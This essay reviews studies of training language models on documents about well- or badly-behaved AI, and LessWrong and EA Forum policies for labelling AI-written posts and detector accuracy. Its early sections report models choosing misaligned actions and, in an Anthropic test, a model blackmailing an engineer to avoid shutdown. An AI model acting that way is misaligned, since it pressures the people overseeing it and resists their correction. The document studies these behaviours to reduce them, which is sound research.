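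In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. One version got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% model-written documents about AI systems facing difficult choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. The documents were written as news articles, research papers, stories and film plots.

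The team then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The added documents covered the same scenarios as the questions drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action, before any training as assistants:

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
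| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the most impressive, because the improvement carried over to questions without matching documents. Descriptions of bad behaviour had a much smaller effect, raising the rate by six points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. After all four models had the same further training as assistants, the one that had seen bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model that had seen good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

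Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is a weak test of what a model would do when it can act. They could train each version only once. The filter used to remove AI discussion flagged more than 9% of the training text, including science fiction and general news about AI, so the filtered model's lower rates are little evidence of the effect of alignment research in particular.

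Larger models have given less encouraging results. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model similar to o4-mini, the company's small reasoning model from 2025, on 230,000 of either the good documents or the bad ones. The models then had the usual training in reasoning, but no safety training. The expected difference appeared on the original questions but was smaller. It mostly disappeared in realistic conversations and tasks that required the model to act, and the model trained on bad documents did better on one test of concern for human welfare.

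In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic had more success training models on stories about admirable AI characters and on text about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should think and behave. In a fictional scenario where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

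The two companies' results may differ because Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good behaviour, or because its later training rewarded harmless conduct while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers to technical tasks. Both companies were also testing their own models.

Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came largely from what the model had absorbed from general text, probably including science fiction, which shaped its behaviour in situations its safety training didn't cover. As evidence, they report that a model misbehaved more in a similar scenario when the AI character had a name other than Claude. This shows that the safety training was partly tied to the name, but not that fiction caused the misbehaviour. The success of the new stories doesn't show that either, since good examples could help whatever the cause.

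Training on documents can have strong but fragile effects. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied a model that assigns ships to trade routes in a fictional world. They trained it on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-dealing charter, then on 8,192 examples of the task that were consistent with both the charter and pursuing profit. When the charter and profit conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 2% of the task examples favoured profit. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so the documents had a more lasting effect on what it said than on what it did.

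These experiments give alignment researchers little reason to stop writing about dangerous AI. If StampyAI's dataset has at most 100,000 entries averaging 5,000 tokens, it contains at most 500 million tokens. That is less than a tenth of the text about bad behaviour that Tice and colleagues added, which had only a small effect. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* calls the group's own writing "a drop in the ocean" and argues that later training removes most of the effect. The group has an interest in saying so because it is known for a scenario in which AI takes over, but the evidence so far mostly supports that conclusion.

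Language models wrote the added documents in all of these experiments, including the documents that improved behaviour, so text is not bad training material just because an AI wrote it.

### Labels, archives and exclusion

Labelling AI text would let developers decide how to use it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) suggests that a model can learn to treat labelled text differently. The experiment trained a model on documents that asserted made-up facts, such as that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared. Before each document was a tag that stated the fact. The experiment used three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model. At the lowest rate, the model accepted a false fact only when the tag was present, but at the two higher rates it also accepted the fact without the tag.

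The experiment's tags named the exact fact, but a wiki label such as "written by AI" would apply equally to a page's true and false claims, so a model that learned to distrust the label would distrust both. A label giving the date and result of the page's last check against its sources would be more useful. It should be in the main text, because software that prepares pages for training often discards everything else.

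Dated archives of human text are the best protection against loss of variety, and they already exist for the general web. Visokay and colleagues could treat crawls from before 2022 as almost entirely human because Common Crawl had kept them. Such archives can't cover later research, and they preserve old errors, such as Wikipedia's false claim about tungsten interceptors, which dates from 2012. But saving originals costs almost nothing. If Gooen published his old drafts beside Claude's summaries, developers and readers could use the human text.

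Excluding text from training is harder to enforce. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, or it can limit how quickly they download pages. A commenter on Turner's post recommended both for writing about misaligned AI, but admitted that neither is foolproof. Neither method affects copies on other sites. If a block also stops search tools, models won't find the wiki's corrections, though they may still find forum posts that repeat the old errors.

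Developers could instead filter out AI text themselves, but few pages are labelled as AI-written. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that earlier studies showed how collapse happens but gave no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. It also notes that models trained repeatedly on their own output can stay fluent while becoming less accurate, so a filter that judges only prose quality would miss the errors. Removing everything a detector flags would also discard accurate pages.

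In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, Gwern suggests that authors should improve a model's text until it is worth reading and training on, which includes making sure that its references exist and support its claims. A wiki could apply this standard by asking crawlers to skip each page until somebody has checked its citations.

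## Forum rules and disputes about whose judgment a text expresses

Even when every citation on a page is accurate, readers may not know whether anyone believes its conclusions. Encyclopedia readers can mostly do without that information, but research notes are full of judgments that no source can confirm, such as how likely a plan is to work or which result surprised the researcher. LessWrong and the EA Forum both have rules to help readers tell whose judgments they are reading. LessWrong requires authors to mark the passages a model wrote, while the EA Forum uses a detector to label whole posts.

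### Why a model's text is not testimony

LessWrong's moderators took much of their reasoning from *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the forum user TsviBT. Testimony is a statement that a particular person believes, vouches for and will answer questions about.

When a researcher asserts that a training method will fail, readers can assume that the researcher has a reason, ask what it is, and see whether the view changes. If the method later works, they can trust that researcher a little less next time. TsviBT argues that readers can do none of this with a sentence from a language model, because nobody holds the view it expresses, and that people therefore shouldn't publish such sentences as though they had written them.

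Testimony also lets readers trace a claim to its origin. In one of TsviBT's examples, David decides that a group should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both rely on Eve, David has only one witness, and he can find that out by asking them. A reader who asks two authors why they believe a claim about alignment may learn only that each posted what a chatbot told them. Since models share many of their errors, the second chatbot adds less evidence than a second witness would.

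Several commenters disputed the premise that models produce text without anything like thought. One pointed out that models already ran code and corrected themselves while working on a problem. That objection has become stronger since 2025, because AI agents now run whole experiments. But the argument doesn't need the premise, because even if models have minds, a model's text is not the testimony of the person who posts it. LessWrong's moderators rely only on this weaker claim.

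TsviBT also argues that there is rarely a good reason to post a model's text. An author who hasn't investigated its surprising claims shouldn't post them, and one who has could write something better. If nothing in the text is surprising, TsviBT doesn't see why anyone would post it. This last step is weak, because a list of who funds which AI safety group wouldn't surprise anyone who knows the field but could save a newcomer a day's work. The argument applies much better to opinions than to reference pages.

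A commenter on the essay illustrated the difference with two imaginary posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. It would still be a disproof if a model had produced it, because anyone can check it. The other is a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, which would be worthless if a model had produced it.

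Many posts contain both kinds of material. The commenter was discussing a LessWrong post that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had used Claude Opus 4.1 to write and had then edited substantially. It contained general arguments and personal statements, including one about spending a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager. Shlegeris then published the draft from before Claude's involvement, and the commenter found the two personal statements in question there word for word. The draft was much better evidence that those statements were his own than a promise that he had checked the text would have been.

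### Whether an author can adopt a model's words

People often take responsibility for words they didn't write, for example when they sign a petition. An author could likewise read a model's draft, agree with every sentence and stand behind it. But agreeing with a fluent sentence takes much less thought than writing one, so an author may sincerely endorse a claim they would never have made unprompted.

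Two LessWrong users thought less of text Claude had edited for them after rereading it. One described dictating a long series of posts and having Claude clean up the transcripts, in a comment on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the site's March 2026 announcement. At first this user saw no real difference from their normal writing. On rereading the transcripts, they found them basically useless and began rewriting everything by hand, though they mostly blamed their own dictation for lacking detail. The other user argued against labels for AI text and had Claude condense the argument to show how well it could do this. Readers found the condensed version emptier than the original. After rereading it more critically, the user agreed and largely changed their mind about labels.

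Two anecdotes can't show how common this is, but both users were judging text about their own ideas, which should be the easiest kind to judge.

Another reply is that ghostwriting predates AI. Dawn Drescher, commenting on the policy that Tremlett and Francis (2026) set out in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, noted that busy senior researchers often talk through a topic with junior colleagues, who then write it up. Drescher saw no reason to treat an AI ghostwriter differently. But a junior colleague understands the subject, can ask what the senior researcher meant, and can answer questions later, whereas a model will often fill a gap in an argument without asking.

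A commenter on TsviBT's essay thought nearly the same objections apply to hiring a person to expand a rough draft, but that this never became a problem because human ghostwriters cost much more than AI. The comparison may therefore be a reason to disclose both human and AI ghostwriting. Nick Laing, an EA Forum user who strongly supports labels, also considers undisclosed human ghostwriting wrong.

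Brad West, who develops posts over several rounds with chatbots, raised the more damaging objection that a rule about wording penalises people who check every step but let a model do the wording. It also misses people who accept a model's mistaken research and write it up in their own words. Laing replied that readers can judge an argument for themselves but can't tell whose words they are reading. Readers can judge reasoning that is laid out in full, but they can't see whether an author opened the sources.

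LessWrong's moderators featured a post on solar storms whose author had used language models for research. Jeffrey Heninger, a LessWrong user, showed it to an expert and reported that the plasma physics was mostly wrong. Marking the AI wording wouldn't have exposed those errors. A moderator who had defended the post conceded that it contained more errors than they would have wanted, but tentatively thought that its main thesis held up and that most complaints about the use of AI missed the point.

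### From a minute per 50 words to labelled blocks

LessWrong's announcement quotes the site's first rule, from 2025. In it, LessWrong asked authors who used AI to help them write to spend at least one minute per 50 words, to include nothing they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. First-time writers could not use AI text.

Under this rule, a 2,000-word post needed 40 minutes. That is enough time to read it several times and edit it, but only enough to check four sources at ten minutes each. An author who took the demand for verification seriously would often have needed several hours. In practice, the ban on AI style mattered most. The moderators say it amounted to a ban on model-written text, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing ones.

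The rule of March 2026 instead sorts text by how the author produced it:

| Model output | Not model output |
|---|---|
| Text that a model wrote | A person's text that a model lightly edited |
| A person's text that a model substantially edited | A person's text that uses facts or arguments found with a model's help |
| A model's text that a person edited | Code |

Authors must put everything in the first column into a block that names the model. The site automatically rejects a post if the text outside these blocks scores above a threshold on an AI-text detector. This check now also applies to established users, who were previously exempt, and the moderators said they would also lower the threshold. A new user's post will probably not be approved if it consists mostly of these blocks.

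The new rule is more permissive than the old one in that it gives model-written text a proper place in a post, but it is strict about a model's draft that a person has revised, even heavily. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, explained that posts there often refer to experiences, such as being surprised by a result. Editing a sentence about being surprised doesn't make it true if a model made up the surprise.

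The block differs from ordinary text mainly in its typeface, and many commenters couldn't tell where it ended. Habryka replied that the aim was to let curious readers find out who wrote a passage without constantly reminding everyone, and that a more obtrusive design would discourage authors from using the blocks. This is a fair concern, since honest authors will stop labeling their text if the label embarrasses them. But one person found that the label disappeared in an RSS reader, a program that collects posts from many sites, which is another reason to put labels in the text itself.

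### Neel Nanda's objection and a moderator's dissent

The best-known objector was Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Gemini with samples of earlier posts and instructions to preserve the style, and then edits the result. Read literally, the rule required labels on four of Nanda's popular posts, and Nanda expected readers to assume that labeled text was worthless. Nanda said that under that requirement the posts would have appeared without labels or on a personal blog.

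Nanda suggested letting authors choose from a range of labels for how much a model contributed. Habryka answered that knowing a post is 50% AI-written doesn't tell readers which statements are testimony. Nanda then proposed a declaration that the author stands by the content as much as if they had written it all. Habryka agreed that this was roughly the right standard but didn't trust authors to apply it, because he had been surprised by how badly they judged their own posts. He said well-regarded users misjudged their posts less often than newcomers, but still too often.

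The two sides disagreed less than the written rule suggested. Habryka said dictation was a completely different use that hadn't come up when the moderators wrote the policy. If the editing after transcription is light, the author doesn't need a block. Suggesting that a section be moved or changing a few scattered sentences is fine, but rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs is not. The moderators also reported that none of Nanda's four posts would have triggered the detector.

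These answers make the policy more sensible, but they are in the comments, and the rule's published definitions still don't mention dictation. The moderators also reassured Nanda partly because of how the posts read, although the new rule was meant to replace judging by style. An author who naturally writes like a chatbot could follow the same process and get a different answer.

Another moderator, Raemon, wanted the site to discourage AI writing more strongly. Raemon worried less about false statements of experience than about authors implicitly vouching that each sentence is interesting and worth adding to the conversation. Raemon would have made the blocks look like quotations so that inattentive readers wouldn't mistake them for the author's own text. Raemon also thought that more than three quarters of LessWrong's users would be wrong to make models a significant part of their writing,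 but accepted Nanda's method because it begins and ends with a lot of human work.

### The EA Forum moves to automatic labels

The EA Forum first relied on authors to disclose their use of AI. A rule that Tremlett and Francis published on 7 May 2026 required anyone whose post contained model-written text to say so at the top. The moderators did not want to ban such text, but they also did not want readers to waste time on thorough-looking posts with only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

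Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who sometimes writes with Claude, objected that a notice at the top implies that something is wrong with the post. Some authors might then avoid using a model even when it would improve their work. Toby Tremlett, one of the two moderators, acknowledged that part of the purpose was to make AI drafting slightly less attractive.

Within two months the moderators had seen two opposite failures. Some people who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, added disclosures they didn't need. Others posted low-effort AI text beneath a claim that they had substantially edited and endorsed it. Readers could learn little from a disclosure, because careful authors were more likely to over-report and careless ones to under-report.

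On 3 July the forum made disclosure optional and began running every post through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Depending on its score, a post is labelled partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or gets no label. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label, and authors can dispute a label. Comments and short posts called quick takes are not labelled. This second version of the policy was still in force in August, and LessWrong does not seem to have replaced its March rule either.

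The automatic label is harder to evade by lying, but it gives readers less information than an author's explanation could. Under the first rule, an author could explain that a model had redrafted their English and that every idea was their own. The moderators recommended this use for non-native speakers, provided they disclosed it. Such a post may now get the same label as one a chatbot wrote from a single prompt, so readers may need a voluntary note from the author to tell them apart. A better system would keep the automatic label and show the author's explanation beside it.

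People still disagree about whether readers have a right to any label. In the discussion of the *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, one user compared labels to the ingredients on a food packet. Another replied that people can't see what is in their food but can see every word of a post, and suggested that compulsory disclosure might be a form of "thought policing". The reply works for style and for arguments that readers can follow step by step, but not for a probability or a report of what happened in an experiment, because readers can't tell from the words alone where either came from.

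### Few counts, and disputes about them

Nearly all of this evidence consists of rules, moderators' impressions and comments from people who cared enough to write. One LessWrong moderator observed that users almost never comment to say a feature worked fine for them, so the threads probably overstate dissatisfaction. The threads show what people disagree about, but they are poor evidence of how many people hold each view.

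The few available counts are hard to compare. In 2025 a LessWrong moderator wrote that the site was getting four or five AI-written submissions a day, roughly 120 to 150 a month, and that they were much worse than the rest. A user who opposed the 2026 rule searched the public page of rejected posts and found that moderators had manually rejected only about a dozen as AI writing in six months, while the site had accepted 507 posts in February alone. The user concluded that manual rejections were under 1% of posts and that the site could safely let more AI text through.

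That conclusion doesn't follow, because software made most of the rejections. A small number of manual rejections could mean that the filter catches nearly everything. Nobody seems to have counted the automatic rejections, which would show how much text the rule excludes, or had people read a random sample of them, which would show how much was worth publishing.

A daily reader of the EA Forum complained that 15 to 20 new posts appeared on a typical day, many of them long, AI-written and from brand-new accounts. Brad West skimmed several examples and couldn't see why they lacked merit. Neither scored the posts blind, so the exchange mainly shows that they applied different standards.

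Newcomers have the most to lose from a mistaken rejection because moderators don't know their work. In *A letter to the Editor*, a newcomer named Richard would accept the rejection of a LessWrong post that is blatantly AI-generated or that the detector scores at 95%. But Richard asks for "quality control, not a purity test", and wants the site to consider whether an informative post deserves readers even if AI helped write it.

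### What a detector measures

Independent tests support the moderators' view that Pangram rarely flags text written without AI. Visokay and colleagues ran it on 20,100 web pages from before the spread of chatbots, and it flagged two. In a non-English test, it caught only 71% of the AI text. In a smaller test, *Synthetic Sources* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human-written texts and all the AI-written ones. Even with no errors in 200 texts, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean seven or eight wrongly flagged posts in a month like LessWrong's February.

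Most of the difficulty is with text that people and models wrote together. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested the detector Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Pangram rarely labelled them "AI", but its false-alarm rate was much higher when the researchers also counted its "mixed" label. The EA Forum's "partly AI-written" label may therefore be less reliable than its strongest one, though the forum sets its own boundaries between labels.

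In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, the AI detector Pangram flagged none of the original research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64% of the versions that a model had only refined. It also missed 98.5% of the AI texts from that set after a humanizer rewrote them. Pangram may therefore flag an honest author who used a model only to polish their text, while a dishonest author can easily avoid being flagged by using a humanizer.

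Even a perfect detector wouldn't show who did the thinking. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) separated the two by testing texts in which a person or a model supplied the ideas and a person or a model wrote the prose. It scored Pangram only on whether it correctly identified who wrote the prose:

| Ideas from | Prose by | Correct verdict | Pangram was right |
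|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Human | 99.9% |
| Model | Person | Human | 96.0% |
| Model | Model | AI | 96.7% |
| Person | Model | – | Not scored |

The second row illustrates Brad West's objection. When a person wrote up a model's ideas, Pangram labeled the text human 96% of the time, which was correct because Pangram classifies only the wording. The last row covers Claude's summaries of Gooen's old drafts, as well as posts that a model writes from researchers' explanations of their ideas. Labeling these texts "AI" would be correct about the prose but could badly mislead readers about whose ideas they were.

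### Whether AI help changes what people write and believe

Experiments suggest that a writer's ideas sometimes change when a model helps with the words, although the division between ideas and prose assumes that they stay the same. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant instructed to favour one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good as people with no assistant. Their answers to a later survey also leaned the same way.

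The study's writing assistant used an early model with a deliberate slant, and the survey came soon after the writing, so the result doesn't show that ordinary chatbots permanently change researchers' minds. But it weakens the idea that AI-written text becomes an author's own testimony once the author endorses it, since the author may honestly agree with a sentence partly because a model suggested it.

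Models can also change a claim when they shorten it. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to generalise too broadly, for example by turning a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. Newer models may do better, and summarising changes a text more than copyediting does.

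If many authors use the same few models, their work may also become more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from a model. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

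*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024) found that essays became more alike when people wrote with a model trained on human feedback, but not when they wrote with its predecessor. Most of the added similarity came from the text the model contributed, while the sentences people wrote stayed about as varied as before. This modestly supports LessWrong's blocks, which separate the model's text from the human author's.

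In a much larger study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research as a whole covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, and scientists engaged with each other 22% less.

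For most of the several decades the study covers, "AI" meant methods for analysing data rather than chatbots that write prose. The study also can't fully separate the effect of the tools from the choices of the people who adopt them, who may prefer subjects with plenty of data. It therefore provides little direct evidence about forum posts. It does show that a tool can help individual researchers while narrowing the range of topics their field studies, and a small field already has fewer people working on neglected questions.

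### One forecast and the people behind it

Authors can record which judgments are theirs and which are the model's without measuring how much of the text the model wrote. They can publish the original draft, as Shlegeris did, or the transcript. One EA Forum user suggested also publishing the conversation with the model, and LessWrong's moderators have considered letting readers open the prompt used for a block of text. These records help readers who have time to study them, but most readers would benefit more from a few lines beside the most important claims saying whose judgment they express.

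The following forecast and its author are invented for illustration. A research note contains the sentence "There is a 25% chance that an AI company will cancel a model release before 2029 because of an outside audit." Mara Lind posted the note and Claude wrote the sentence. A detector would probably label it AI-written, and a line at the top might say that Lind reviewed the text. Neither would tell a funder whether to rely on the 25%. A short record could:

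| What the funder needs to know | Record beside the forecast |
|---|---|
| Who chose the question | Lind, after a company postponed a release |
| Who read the sources | Claude read six audit reports; Lind read two of them |
| Who holds the probability | Claude proposed 25%; Lind believes 10% |
| Who will answer for it | Lind, who will reply to questions and score the forecast in 2029 |

Filling in the third row changes the forecast. Lind let the 25% stand because it seemed reasonable in a fluent paragraph, and noticed the disagreement only when entering a number on the form. The note should now give Lind's 10% and explain why it differs from Claude's estimate. If Lind had no view, the row should record that nobody holds the probability, as is presumably true of many uncited percentages on the Longterm Wiki.

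The second row shows the funder what to check next. Four of the six reports have had no human reader, so if the forecast depends on one of them, someone should read it before the funder spends money. If Lind's forecasts keep turning out wrong, the funder will know whose estimates to discount.
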